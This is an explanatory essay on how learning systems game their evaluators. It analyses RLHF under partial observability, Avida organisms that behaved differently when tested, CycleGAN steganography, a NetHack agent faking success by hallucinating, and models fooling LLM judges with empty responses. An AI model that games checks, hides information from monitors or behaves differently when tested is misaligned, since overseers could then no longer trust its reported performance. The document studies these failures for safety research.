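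A second example reverses the evaluator's difficulty. The agent installs the programming language Python and can then add NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, the NumPy installation logs only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as no attempt. A "verbose" option also logs success, but the log is long and the evaluator would rather not read it. The policy that is actually best is to install NumPy with the default logging. The parameter $p_{\text{default}}$ is the evaluator's trust that an absence of log messages means success.

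With even odds of success and a penalty of 1 for the long log, the threshold is a trust of 0.3. The agent skips NumPy and still gets credit for it if trust is above that level, but installs it with the verbose option to show that it did the work if trust is lower. RLHF never selects the quiet installation, because skipping NumPy leaves the same silent log with no risk of an error message.

In four of the combinations tested in this example, the agent chose verbose logging although the formula predicted that it would skip NumPy. The reward model may be responsible. It gave each state one fixed number, which is enough to reproduce $G_{\text{obs}}$ exactly for the CUDA installer but not for NumPy. With NumPy, silence makes stopping look better after Python than at the start, but the model has only one number for having stopped.

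These experiments check the algebra. The evaluator was a formula and the installer's world had seven states, so the results are not evidence of how suspicious people are when they read logs.

### Allowing for the evaluator's view

The problem arises partly from falsely assuming that the evaluator saw everything. If the designers know what the evaluator sees and believes, they can instead fit the reward model by searching for state rewards that would lead a person with those beliefs to make the observed choices. Lang and colleagues tried this in four settings, all with a penalty of 1.

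| Setting | Truly best | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF that models the evaluator's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, success 1 in 2, suspicion 0.5 | normal logging | discards errors | discards errors |
| CUDA, success 1 in 10, suspicion 0.9 | stops after drivers | normal logging | stops after drivers |
| NumPy, success 1 in 2, trust 0.9 | quiet installation | skips NumPy | quiet installation |
| NumPy, success 1 in 2, trust 0.1 | quiet installation | verbose logging | quiet installation |

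The corrected method reached the true optimum in three of the four settings, while ordinary RLHF reached it in none. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three results, the CUDA case with rare success, to luck, because the feedback in both CUDA settings does not fully determine the rewards.

The gap comes from successful installations, which produce the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. The evaluator's choices therefore depend only on the average value of the two kinds of success. Suppose the evaluator considers them equally likely, and each is truly worth 10. A reward model that assigns 20 to a success with errors discarded and 0 to a success with normal logging has the same average, so it predicts the same choices. But a policy trained on that reward model would discard errors, because doing so would have an average return of 8, against −1.5 for normal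 logging. More comparisons would not help, since both sets of values fit every one of them.

In the paper's notation, the evaluator's beliefs form a matrix $\mathbf{B}$ that turns true returns into expected returns for each observation. Adding $G'$ to the returns doesn't affect the evaluator's choices if $\mathbf{B}G' = 0$. The matrix $\mathbf{\Gamma}$ turns rewards for single states into returns for whole sequences, so only changes that $\mathbf{\Gamma}$ can produce matter. Lang and colleagues call the set of changes that meet both conditions the ambiguity, $\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$. Unlimited feedback determines the true return, up to a constant, exactly when this set contains only zero.

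The ambiguity contains only zero in the NumPy example. Feedback on the unambiguous logs determines the value of stopping after Python, and the value of a quiet installation then follows from the average. In such cases, small errors in the assumptions about the evaluator, represented by $\mathbf{B}$, lead to only small errors in the inferred returns. Where ambiguity remains, correcting for the evaluator's view can do harm. In one of the paper's examples, some of the reward functions that fit the feedback perfectly lead to worse policies than maximising $J_{\text{obs}}$.

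Lang and colleagues show that under ordinary RLHF, evaluators sometimes cannot fix the problem by answering more cleverly. In their example, an agent has three options, two of which lead to outcomes that look the same. One of these two is the best option, but it occasionally produces the third outcome instead. Whatever the evaluators answer, RLHF has to give the two identical-looking outcomes the same reward. If that reward is higher than the third outcome's, the agent prefers the other option in the pair, which never produces the third outcome. If it is lower, the agent chooses the third option.

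The larger obstacle to the remedy, as the paper acknowledges, is that nobody can write down $\mathbf{B}$ for a real person, because people do not assign probabilities to complete histories of a computer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces complete histories with features, such as whether the hand is holding the ball. A rater who approves of the hovering hand because it seems to hold the ball has revealed that holding the ball is good. Designers who know what the rater believed can credit the approval to grasping rather than hovering. The 2024 model is a special case of this one, and the ambiguity disappears when the beliefs people form across all observations can be combined to describe everything that can actually happen.

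But someone or something still has to distinguish a grasp from a hover, or the policy will earn the new reward for the old behaviour. Lang and Forré suggest that a very capable AI model could supply the true features, and an adapted version of it could supply the features a person would perceive. The adapted model would have to overlook what people overlook. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal, and they have not tested it.

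Li and colleagues criticise the whole approach because it needs hand-specified belief states, which do not carry over to agents working in open-ended language. They train a second model to read the complete record of what the agent did and report any deception. A verifier then turns the reports it can confirm into penalties. This is closer to the white lines in the robot hand's scene than to a model of the raters' beliefs, because it reduces what goes unseen.

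### The robot hand in the same terms

For the hand, a state includes the positions of the fingers and the ball in three dimensions. The observation function is the camera, which discards depth, and $B$ is what raters believe when they see the hand covering the ball. Let a real grasp have a value of 1 and anything else 0. For simplicity, suppose a hover looks exactly like a grasp and raters seeing either are 90 percent sure it is a grasp. With the success rates invented earlier, 5 percent for grasping and 80 percent for hovering, a policy that tries to grasp has a true average of 0.05, which raters estimate as 0.045. A policy that hovers has a true average of 0, but raters estimate it as 0.72, all of which is overestimation. The hovering policy therefore shows deceptive inflation relative to the grasping policy.

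The theorem may not strictly cover this case. It compares the best possible policies, and the best possible hand might grasp the ball every time. That would look as good as a perfect hover, so the truly best policy would be among those that look best, and the theorem would not apply. However, the calculation behind the proof requires only two policies, one of which is truly worse but looks better. Lang and colleagues state this as a separate lemma, which fits a hand that is still bad at grasping.

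The hovering policy also counts as overjustification. Raters slightly underestimated real grasps because they were only 90 percent sure that those grasps had happened. A policy that never grasps gives them no real grasps to underestimate, so its underestimation error falls along with its true return. The agent that skips NumPy gets both labels for the same reason. The formal definition is wider than its name suggests, since neither policy justifies anything.

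### Calling the result deceptive

The definitions and the proof do not describe what goes on inside the policy. The belief $B$ belongs to the evaluator and affects the policy only through the reward. In the CUDA experiments, the policy was the best action for each of seven states, calculated by a standard procedure. Such a policy can lack all three parts of modelled intent and still select the command that discards errors.

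Emmons told Filan that this was deliberate, and that the definition is "agnostic to the agent's internal mental processes". He and his co-authors followed Park and colleagues, who define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. A rise in overestimation represents the false beliefs, and a rise in $J_{\text{obs}}$ represents that pursuit.

The definition lets someone who knows the true returns and the evaluator's beliefs test for deceptive inflation without examining the policy's internals. It also covers the harm whether it comes from habit or planning, and an evaluator who wrongly believes that CUDA is working has the same problem either way. But the word "deceptive", like "trick", suggests an aim, and deceptive inflation alone doesn't show whether a system would adapt if the evaluator's view changed.

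The definition also depends heavily on the evaluator and the reference policy. Emmons and Filan discuss a robot that opens a refrigerator door in front of someone who, for no good reason, concludes that it has cleaned the house. Emmons replies that the definition makes most sense for trained policies. If opening the door reliably earned approval, the robot would learn to do it through RLHF, and "deception" would then seem a more natural word. That is a reasonable answer, but the definition only compares two policies and does not consider how they were trained.

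Filan also notes that if the truly best policy happens to explain a great deal to the evaluator, an ordinary policy that explains less could count as deceptive. Conversely, a policy that misleads people less than the truly best one does not count as deceptive, however false the beliefs it leaves them with. Lang and colleagues considered letting users of the definition choose their own reference policy, but decided this would make it too easy to get a misleading answer.

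The false belief also depends on the evaluator not knowing the agent's policy. The paper shows that $J_{\text{obs}}$ equals $J$ if the evaluator knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly. Someone who knew that the installer always discarded errors would treat a log without CUDA as proof of failure, so hiding errors would no longer benefit the agent. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study assistants that withhold information from a person. They call this "interference" rather than "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form well-calibrated beliefs. They also prove that an assistant that fully shares a person's goals must sometimes withhold information, for instance to signal something more important that only it knows.

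In one of the smaller examples in *When your AIs deceive you*, an agent chooses among four options. The evaluator cannot tell the best option's outcome from a disastrous one, and RLHF selects the third option because it avoids that risk. Changing the value of the fourth option, which looks the same as the third, turns the evaluator's underestimate of the third into an overestimate. The agent still chooses the third option, for the same reason. Lang and colleagues infer that training rewards whatever makes the evaluator think well of the result, rather than misleadingness as such, so false beliefs help the policy only when they make the result look better.

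## Digital organisms that stopped replicating when tested

Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, was trying to stop self-copying programs from getting faster when he found that they had evolved to behave differently in a test than they did the rest of the time. By contrast, the installer that Lang and colleagues describe follows the same rule for its error messages whether or not anybody reads the log.

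### Programs that compete for processor time

Ofria's programs ran in Avida, a system for studying evolution that the physicist Chris Adami developed at Caltech with Ofria's help. Each "digital organism" is a short program that copies itself, and its genome is its list of instructions. *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* describes how an organism copies its instructions one at a time, with occasional errors that serve as mutations, and then divides. The new copy goes to a random place in the virtual world and replaces any organism already there. Organisms compete for space and processor time, so the fastest copiers tend to spread without a fitness function to rank them.

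Avida also supplies the organisms with numbers and gives extra processor time to those that perform certain simple logical operations, or tasks, on them. In O'Neill's *Digital Evolution* (2003), Adami compares this to the way microbes get energy from chemical reactions. One task, AND, takes two binary numbers and puts a 1 wherever both have a 1. Performing it requires at least nine instructions in the right order. *The genotype encodes the phenotype of a digital organism* shows an organism that performs a similar task, NAND, with a genome of only 12 instructions.

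Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. A lineage can do well by performing tasks and copying itself faster, or by becoming robust, so that a random mutation is less likely to ruin it. Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001), including Ofria, found in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest* that robustness can matter more than speed. They had 12 pairs of organisms compete at several mutation rates. One organism in each pair copied itself more than one and a half times as fast as the other, but the slower one won in every pair once mutations were frequent enough. To study robustness by itself, Ofria wanted to keep speed from improving.

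### A test with fixed inputs

Lehman and colleagues give the fullest account of Charles Ofria's experiment. He set Avida to pause at every mutation, run the mutant in an isolated test environment and measure how fast it replicated. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Otherwise the mutant stayed in the population. Replication rates should then have stopped improving. They stayed level at first but later began to rise again.

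Ofria eventually found that the test environment gave every mutant the same input numbers. Organisms had evolved that stopped replicating when they received those numbers and replicated as usual otherwise. In the test they appeared not to replicate, so the system let them through. Avida has conditional instructions, which make a program's next step depend on a value, so a response like this does not need complex code.

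Halting in the test protects later mutations that speed up copying, because the test cannot detect them in an organism that has stopped. Halting does not itself make the organism replicate faster in the population. The filter may also have preserved halting once it evolved. Lehman and colleagues do not say where the system got the parent's replication rate, but if it came from the same test, a mutant that no longer halted would have looked much faster than its halted parent, and the system would have deleted it.

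The evaluator here is the test, which could not detect what an organism did with numbers other than the test's own. This is gaming by misjudgement, since the system would have deleted these mutants if it had measured how fast they would copy themselves in the population. Unlike the raters of the robot hand, however, the test could only remove organisms, not reward them. The organisms benefited from outcompeting one another, and the test's error helped the faster ones only by leaving them in the population.

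### Random inputs and occasional performance

Ofria next drew the test's inputs from the same random distribution as those in the ordinary environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. The organisms now performed the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time, so one that happened not to perform them in the test could pass and perform them afterwards.

A simplified model, which leaves out most of what happens in Avida, shows why this works. Suppose an organism performs a task with probability $p$ on any occasion, independently of what it did before. The test is one occasion, and the system deletes any mutant that performs the task there. The organism then has one later occasion on which to benefit. It passes with probability $1-p$ and benefits later with probability $p$, so the chance of both is

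$$p(1-p) = \tfrac14 - \left(p - \tfrac12\right)^2$$

The squared term is never negative, so the chance is highest at $p = \tfrac12$, where it is 25 percent. An organism that always performs the task never passes, and one that never performs it always passes but gains nothing. Lehman and colleagues also use one half to explain this round, but as an example, not a measurement.

More tests of the same kind would have reduced the problem without ending it. If the system tests each mutant $k$ times and deletes it for performing the task even once, a mutant that performs the task with probability $p$ has a $p(1-p)^k$ chance of both passing and benefiting. This chance is highest at $p = 1/(k+1)$. With nine tests, the most successful organism performs the task one time in ten, and its chance falls to about 4 percent.

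The peak at one half also depends on counting only one later occasion. Suppose instead that an organism has many chances to perform the task, and that performing it every time would triple its copying rate. Performing it with probability $p$ then multiplies the rate by $1+2p$ on average. If every offspring has to pass a single test, the number of surviving offspring, relative to an organism that never performs the task, is

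$$(1-p)(1+2p)$$

This is highest at $p = \tfrac14$, where it is 1.125. At $p = \tfrac12$, the losses in the test cancel the gain in speed. But Ofria's system tested only mutants. If half the offspring are exact copies and skip the test, the first factor becomes $1-p/2$, and the best value of $p$ rises to $\tfrac34$. Under these assumptions, selection favours a value of $p$ that depends on how often offspring face the test.

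Lehman and colleagues write that the organisms "made use of randomness" but do not explain where the randomness came from. It could have come from the inputs. For example, suppose a program performed its task only when the first number it received was odd, and passed the test only when it did not perform the task. With random inputs, it would pass about half the time and later perform the task about half the time. If the fixed inputs of the earlier test had started with an even number, the same program would have passed every time.

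### Measuring replication where it happened

Ofria finally fixed the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage instead of relying on the isolated test. The system deleted, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. In the model, performing the task at any frequency above zero raises an organism's average speed, so an organism can no longer gain speed without the increase appearing in its replication rate.

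Ofria could directly measure the quantity he cared about, how fast the organisms copied themselves in the population. The white lines in the robot hand's scene did not allow this, and it is seldom possible outside a simulation. Richard Lenski, a biologist who uses Avida alongside experiments on bacteria, told O'Neill that the system allows researchers to observe evolution "with absolute precision". The rising rates in the population alerted Ofria, but the system did not respond to them because it used only the isolated test to decide which mutants to keep.

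### Responding to a cue without knowing about a test

The organisms that halted on the fixed inputs behaved differently in the test, but they could hardly have represented an experimenter. They received numbers and had no information about Ofria, the comparison with their parents or the deletion that followed. They also couldn't have learned from experience that the test was dangerous, because the system deleted those that failed and those that passed were unharmed. Deletion affected only which genomes were left to make copies. These genomes were probably short; in another Avida experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, the ancestral organism had 50 instructions.

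The fixed numbers were a cue that regularly accompanied the test and could trigger a useful response. Many plants flower when the nights reach a certain length, so a grower can make them flower out of season by changing the lighting. Similarly, an organism that halted on Ofria's numbers would presumably also have halted if those numbers had appeared in the ordinary environment, where halting could only hurt it. In a test with different numbers, it would have replicated as usual. An organism that knew it was in a test would have had some way to connect the numbers with what the test measured or with what happened to fast mutants, and might have held back even when the numbers changed.

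Ofria's second version of the test came close to checking this, because it changed the numbers but kept the threat of deletion. Lehman and colleagues report that the change improved the situation, which suggests that the organisms had been responding to the numbers themselves. Their later strategy required no detection, so it doesn't suggest that they had found another way to detect the test.

Ofria's organisms behaved differently when they were under observation, and a conditional instruction is enough to explain this. If the robot hand had responded to observation by following a moving camera, many people would have taken this as a sign that it was aware of being watched. The value that triggered the organisms' halt reliably indicated that the test was running, so it arguably represented the evaluator in a weak sense. But it carried no information about what the test would measure or conclude,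 and the first part of modelled intent requires that information.

Performing a task only some of the time is even further from modelled intent. An organism that performs a task half the time follows the same rule inside the test and outside it. The test gives the wrong result because it covers only one occasion, and the system keeps only the mutants that happened not to perform the task then. Searching for organisms that behave differently under test would have found none, but testing one organism repeatedly would have revealed its true average speed.

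### How well documented the episode is

The story appears to rest on Ofria's recollection. Lehman and colleagues cite Wilke and colleagues' 2001 *Nature* paper at the start of the anecdote, but only for the line of research. The paper's abstract and opening page describe paired populations and competitions between them, and mention neither an isolated test nor the deletion of faster mutants. The episode may have happened after the paper was submitted. *Nature* received the paper in December 2000, whereas Zimmer (2005), writing in the magazine *Discover*, places the episode "not long ago".

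Lenski's description to O'Neill of an Avida experiment is independent evidence that researchers used this kind of design. The experiment tested every new mutation before it entered a population, then allowed or blocked it according to its effect on fitness. Lenski wanted to find out how much neutral and harmful mutations matter for long-term adaptation. He did not mention any organisms that evaded the test.

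The two accounts of Ofria's experiment agree on the main point but differ on what the organisms did in the test. Zimmer writes that they stopped processing numbers, which would have lost them the extra processor time but let them keep copying at a basic speed. Lehman and colleagues write that they stopped replicating. Either response could have got a faster mutant past the filter. Zimmer describes only the test with fixed inputs, so the random inputs and the final repair are known only from Lehman and colleagues' 2018 account, which Ofria co-wrote. Neither account gives replication rates, the number of runs or the code of any organism that evaded the test. The code would be particularly useful because it could show exactly what the organisms responded to.

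### "Recognise" and "play dead"

Lehman and colleagues write that the organisms had evolved to "recognize those inputs", while Zimmer writes that they "recognized they were being tested". The evidence supports only the first claim. A login program recognises a password in the sense that it responds differently to one particular string, and an organism could recognise Ofria's numbers in the same sense. Recognising a test, however, requires some idea of what a test is. Zimmer also writes that the organisms had tricked Ofria, and quotes Ofria speaking as the organisms, "Let's play dead." Ofria knew how the programs worked and need not have meant this literally.

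The phrase "plays dead" need not imply intent, since people also say it of opossums, usually without supposing that the animal has a plan. Lehman and colleagues put it in quotation marks and add "in effect". Their comparison of the test to a predator is inexact, because a predator eats living prey, while Ofria's test removed only organisms that had become faster. An organism could have survived by copying itself at its parent's speed. The heading of their anecdote, "Learning to Play Dumb on the Test", is more accurate in one respect, because the test failed to detect an ability. But "learning" suggests that individual organisms changed their behaviour after some experience, whereas the population changed over generations.

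Neither phrase suits the organisms that performed tasks at random, because they did nothing special in the test. Park and colleagues call the case "cheating the safety test", which implies that the organisms broke a rule. Some language models write that they are probably being tested, which at least gives researchers a statement to examine, but Ofria's organisms left only their code and a record of how fast they copied it.

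## Learners that misled automated judges

Ofria's test was a program that could only delete organisms, but in much of machine learning a program supplies the entire score. Programs are cheaper than human raters and don't get tired, but they can miss things that any human rater would notice.

### A photograph stored in a map

CycleGAN (2017) translates one kind of image into another, such as aerial photographs into maps. It learns from a set of photographs and a set of maps, which don't have to be matched. It trains two networks together, $F$, which turns a photograph $x$ into a map, and $H$, which turns a map $y$ into a photograph.

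Without matched pairs, no one can tell $F$ what the right map is, so two other scores take the place of a right answer. The adversarial loss comes from another network, the discriminator, which learns to estimate how likely it is that a given map is real and not one of $F$'s. Training adjusts $F$ to raise that estimate, and a second discriminator does the same job for $H$'s photographs. On its own, this would allow $F$ to draw a convincing map of some other town. The cycle-consistency loss therefore compares each picture with what comes back after a round trip:

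$$\|H(F(x)) - x\| + \|F(H(y)) - y\|$$

The bars stand for the total difference between two pictures, which training is meant to minimize. The designers hoped that $F$ would have to draw the right streets and buildings, because $H$ would need them to restore the photograph.

In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained the networks on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps and found that the photographs came back from the round trip almost unchanged. A perfect round trip should be impossible, because a map shows a building as the same plain shape whether its roof is white or dark and wherever the surrounding trees are, so $H$ should have to guess these details. One photograph, which the networks had not seen in training, showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map had solid grey there, yet the returned photograph had the dots in the right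 places.

Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. When Chu and his co-authors boosted the local contrast of the generated map, they found a fine, faint pattern in the areas that had looked flat, which a real map did not have. An image has plenty of room for a hidden message. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels with three colour values per pixel has 196,608 values, each on a scale of 256 levels. Shifting each value by at most one level could store one binary digit per value, or about 24 kilobytes in total. That is about as much as an ordinary compressed photograph with the same dimensions takes up, and nobody looking at the map would notice the shifts.

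Several tests showed that $H$ was getting most of its information about the photograph from the faint pattern. Chu and colleagues added random noise to 50 generated maps and translated them back into photographs. Noise of only about 3 levels in 256 changed the photographs nearly as much as any amount of noise could. Saving the map as a JPEG file, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that shifted neighbouring pixels together did little harm, although that kind of change would affect the visible streets and blocks.

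They also pasted a tree into a grass field in one photograph, in two different places, and recorded how each tree changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, the photograph generated from it had both trees. The change for one tree spread far beyond the tree's position, and adding it to the map of a different scene did not reliably produce a tree. So the pattern was not a simple set of symbols that a person could read by raising the contrast.

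Finally, they adjusted a map's pixels until $H$ turned it into a photograph they had chosen in advance. Changes too small to see were enough for virtually any map. The necessary changes shrank as training went on, which means that $H$ had grown more sensitive to faint patterns while $F$ was learning to produce them.

The cycle-consistency loss correctly measured that the photographs were recovered, but it was not designed to check how. In that respect the case resembles the boat in CoastRunners. The discriminator, however, did misjudge the maps. Although it received every pixel, it failed to check for a pattern that real maps lack, and so did not push the generator to remove it.

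CycleGAN's training also uses its judges more fully than the robot hand's training did. The hand's training adjusted its policy using a single number, whereas CycleGAN's training procedure calculates, through $H$ and the discriminator, how changing each pixel of the map would affect the scores. Chu and colleagues compare this to a continual attack on $H$, meaning a search for small changes to an input that force a network to give a chosen output. Only the training procedure has this access, since $F$ receives a photograph and returns a map, and has no input that describes a discriminator. Dharna and colleagues introduce the case as an example of "collusion", which is apt if it means only that two networks with a shared score adapted to each other.

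Chu and colleagues suggested giving the maps a fourth channel, besides the three for colour, in which $F$ could store the extra information openly. They had not yet tried it. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (2019) later introduced two training defences that greatly reduced the hidden pattern and improved the translations.

### A hallucinated Oracle

In NetHack, the dungeon game from the first section, one standard task is to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. The agent earns 50 points on arrival and nothing before that, so an untrained agent has almost no chance of earning the reward. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) added a reward for apparent progress. They showed the language model Llama 2 pairs of the short messages the game displays, such as "The door opens.", and asked it which suggested more progress. They then fitted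 a reward model to its choices using the Bradley-Terry rule, as in the robot hand's training.

No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. The new agents appeared to succeed about 40 percent of the time according to Dharna and colleagues, or about 30 percent according to the original paper. But when the researchers examined the agents' behavior, they found that the agents almost never left the first level.

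An agent would survive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose flesh causes hallucinations, then kill and eat it. While a character hallucinates, NetHack displays each monster as a randomly chosen one. The agent approached another monster and stayed near it without attacking until the game displayed it as the Oracle. The program that tested for success checked only how the neighbouring character appeared, so it marked the task complete.

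Holding back from attack mattered because each turn the monster stayed alive was another chance for it to appear as the Oracle. Suppose the game chooses among 400 equally likely appearances every turn. The chance of seeing the Oracle at least once is then $1 - (399/400)^{100}$, or about 22 percent, over 100 turns, and about 39 percent over 200.

In NetHack, the agent's view was as distorted as the checker's. The robot hand's raters saw a grasp that the simulator's data would have contradicted, but the false Oracle was on the screen that the NetHack agent itself received. The only sign of the hallucination was the abbreviation "Hallu" in the status line at the bottom. The agent's input included information from that line, so it probably could have told a hallucinated Oracle from a real one, but it had no reason to, because both were worth 50 points. Klissarov and colleagues write that the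 agent learned to "dream of the goal state". That is more accurate than "feign success", the phrase in Dharna and colleagues' abstract, because feigning means showing something other than what one believes.

Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the trick, presumably because they never completed the whole sequence even once. The progress reward favoured fighting and exploring, and it gave some of its highest scores to messages offering the player a corpse to eat, which may have made the agent more likely to eat yellow mold by accident. Klissarov and colleagues call the result "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that produce acceptable behaviour separately can produce an exploit together. The outcome was also fragile. When they reworded the instructions to Llama 2 with little change in meaning, the resulting agent went down into the dungeon to look for the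 real Oracle.

The fix was to count success only if the agent is not hallucinating. Agents trained with both rewards still sometimes solved this version, though less often than the original.

### Puzzles with false labels

A checker that reads one symbol off a screen is easy to fool. Language models can read code and explanations, so researchers have used them to judge work that no simple rule can assess. *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) describes ACES, a system that writes Python puzzles meant to be both hard and varied.

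To measure difficulty, ACES has a language model attempt each puzzle 50 times and discards any puzzle that it never solves. To measure variety, it uses a list of 20 skills, such as recursion and hashing. A labelling model labels each puzzle with the skills needed to solve it, and ACES files the puzzle in an archive under that combination. A combination can include up to five skills, which gives 21,700 possible combinations. In each round, ACES picks a target combination, takes three puzzles from nearby parts of the archive, and prompts a generating model for new puzzles that need the target skills.

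In early experiments, the generating model wrote simple, generic puzzles and listed the requested skills in their descriptions, whether or not the code used them. The labelling model accepted these descriptions, so ACES filed the puzzles under rare combinations of skills. Because ACES picks combinations evenly, a puzzle that is the only one filed under its combination serves as an example every time that combination is picked, while one of a hundred puzzles under a common combination rarely does. The puzzles with false descriptions therefore became examples for later ones, and the false descriptions spread.

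The generating model stayed the same throughout this process. Selection acted on the texts in the archive, and the model imitated whatever texts survived. The first false description is also easy to explain. A model asked for a puzzle about tree traversal may well describe its puzzle as being about tree traversal, even if its attempt to write one failed. Dharna and colleagues call the episode "lying", but a failed attempt followed by copying would produce the same archive.

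Pourcel and colleagues solved the problem by having a language model describe each finished puzzle without any mention of the target skills. The labelling model then read this independent description along with the code. (Dharna and colleagues say it read only the code, and they give ten skills instead of 20.) The difficulty score came from running programs and was harder to game, but Pourcel and colleagues point out one way to do it, though they never saw it happen. A puzzle that randomly accepted any answer one time in 50 would have about a 64 percent chance of being "solved" at least once in 50 attempts, and would usually look extremely hard.

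A more recent case shows that a learner can mislead a judge without making a false claim. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimizer that rewrote the instructions for a model whose explanations a language model graded. The judge gave heavy weight to certain technical terms, and the optimizer added a fixed preamble full of them to every explanation, which raised the grades without adding substance. The judge had agreed with human labels 80 percent of the time on the small sample used to tune it, but only 51.9 percent on the full set. The paper says the optimizer "observed" the judge's preference. If that is literally true, the optimizer had some representation of its evaluator, which the generating model's behavior in ACES did not require.

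### A search that broke its own scorer

*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) applied a similar archive to safety testing. The system searched for many different prompts that would lead a target model to give unsafe responses, so that developers could learn its weaknesses. In one version, a safety classifier estimated the probability that each response was unsafe, and the search kept the prompts with the highest estimates.

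Some of the prompts it kept did not break the target model. Mikayel Samvelyan, who worked on the project, told Dharna and colleagues that the search had produced text so unusual that it confused the classifier as well. The classifier labelled safe responses as unsafe, so the archive filled with useless prompts.

Searching for the highest score makes such errors much more likely to matter. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one safe response in a thousand, which would be a good record in everyday use. Even if the target model always behaves safely, a search that tries 100,000 prompts will find about a hundred of those errors and keep them all. If it then generates variations on the prompts it kept, much of its effort will go into prompts whose responses the classifier misjudges.

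The problem became clear when GPT-4 was used as a second judge. The version that maximised the classifier's score did better than the alternative according to that classifier, but worse according to GPT-4. The alternative asked a language model to compare two responses and choose the more unsafe one, and the researchers adopted it as their standard method. One likely advantage is that a comparison has no maximum score. The classifier's estimates could not exceed 1, and once the archive was full of prompts scoring near 1, the search made few further changes, while the comparing judge kept finding improvements. Comparison does not always prevent the problem, though, since the people misled by the robot hand were also choosing between two clips.

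### Training that collapsed into empty answers

Language models also judge the answers of other language models that are being trained to solve problems. A simple rule that compares an answer with the correct one will reject many good answers that use different wording or notation, but a judging model can allow for these differences. The judge typically receives the question, the correct answer and the learner's response, and marks the response right or wrong. The learner receives a reward of 1 if the response is marked right and 0 otherwise.

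Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained the model Qwen2.5-7B in this way on 30,000 questions. The judge was the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, and the training method was REINFORCE, the one-line update rule from the first section. Partway through training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). After training, the researchers gave the model 5,000 new questions. Its entire response was "Thought Process:" for 94.26 percent of them and "Let's solve this problem step by step." for another 3 percent. The judge marked about 90 percent of these responses correct.

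Human raters can also approve bad answers from language models, but none would accept a bare heading as the solution to thousands of different problems. The judge did, even though it had been given the correct answer. Many real solutions begin with phrases like these, so the learner only had to write the opening and stop.

Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such responses, including single punctuation marks and a blank space, on a range of judges. They instructed the general-purpose judges to reject any unclear or incomplete solution. Qwen2.5-72B still accepted the empty responses 67 percent of the time on average. GPT-4o averaged 15 percent but accepted one phrase on 54 percent of a set of school arithmetic problems. Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 12 percent but accepted a blank space on 58 percent of the problems in another set. Newer judges vary. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and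 Qin, 2026) reports that, on mathematics problems, Qwen3.6-35B accepted a lone opening brace 85 percent of the time but rarely accepted any other empty response, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted each empty response on at most 1.5 percent of problems.

Zhao and colleagues propose training the judge on examples of what it gets wrong. They took the first sentence of each of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled it incorrect, and added these examples to 160,000 ordinary training examples. Their smaller retrained judge accepted the ten test responses only 0.1 percent of the time on average, although none of these responses had been in its training data. It agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did.

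A judge can do well on a fixed list of bad responses and still fail in training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports on a small judging model that did very well on fixed tests but failed when a learner trained against it, until training collapsed. The researchers noticed because they regularly had GPT-4o grade 1,000 of the learner's responses and compared its grades with the judge's. Zhao and colleagues showed that GPT-4o also has blind spots, so this method works only if the two judges do not make the same mistakes. Lyu and co-authors later found a possible cause of the failure. The extra training that had made the judge more accurate on ordinary answers had also raised its acceptance of a lone brace from 13 to 63 percent.

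To predict which of a judge's blind spots a learner would exploit, Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often the learner already gives a certain kind of empty response by how often the judge accepts it. If a learner gives a response 4 percent of the time and the judge accepts it 60 percent of the time, a training step with 256 responses will reward it about six times. A response that the learner gives only 1 percent of the time will earn about two rewards, even if the judge accepts it 90 percent of the time.

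The researchers tested this in 36 training runs with seven judges. In all twelve runs that led to exploitation, the learner first exploited the response with the highest product. The response that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where honest answers rarely succeed and an undeserved reward stands out more from the other attempts at the same question. Exploitation was also hard to stop by banning one response at a time. In two runs, the researchers automatically rejected the response that had won before, and a different one took over with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps out of 300.

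The prediction treats the learner as a source of responses with certain frequencies and the judge as a filter. It uses no information about what the learner represents, and the argument from selection requires none. Its scope is limited in two ways. First, the learner was small, with 1.5 billion parameters, and it hardly ever gave empty responses on its own (19 in 174,760), so Lyu and colleagues had to teach it to produce them before the experiment. Second, a learner that did represent its judge might find a blind spot without first coming across it by chance, in which case past frequencies would predict its behaviour poorly.

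### Whether a judge without beliefs can be deceived

To deceive someone, in the ordinary sense, is to give them a false belief. The cycle-consistency loss subtracts one picture from another, and NetHack's success check compares symbols. Neither has beliefs, so a learner can't deceive them, even when it makes them return the wrong result. People may still be deceived, since anyone who read the 40 percent success rate before watching the agents play would have believed that they were reaching the Oracle. But that belief didn't sustain the behaviour, because the agents would have received the same rewards if nobody had looked at the figure. The robot hand, by contrast, was rewarded only because people preferred what they saw.

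The mathematics of Lang and colleagues also applies to automated judges if the program's score replaces the return as it appears to a human evaluator. An automated judge can therefore overestimate a policy in exactly the sense they define, even though "deceptive" no longer refers to anyone's state of mind.

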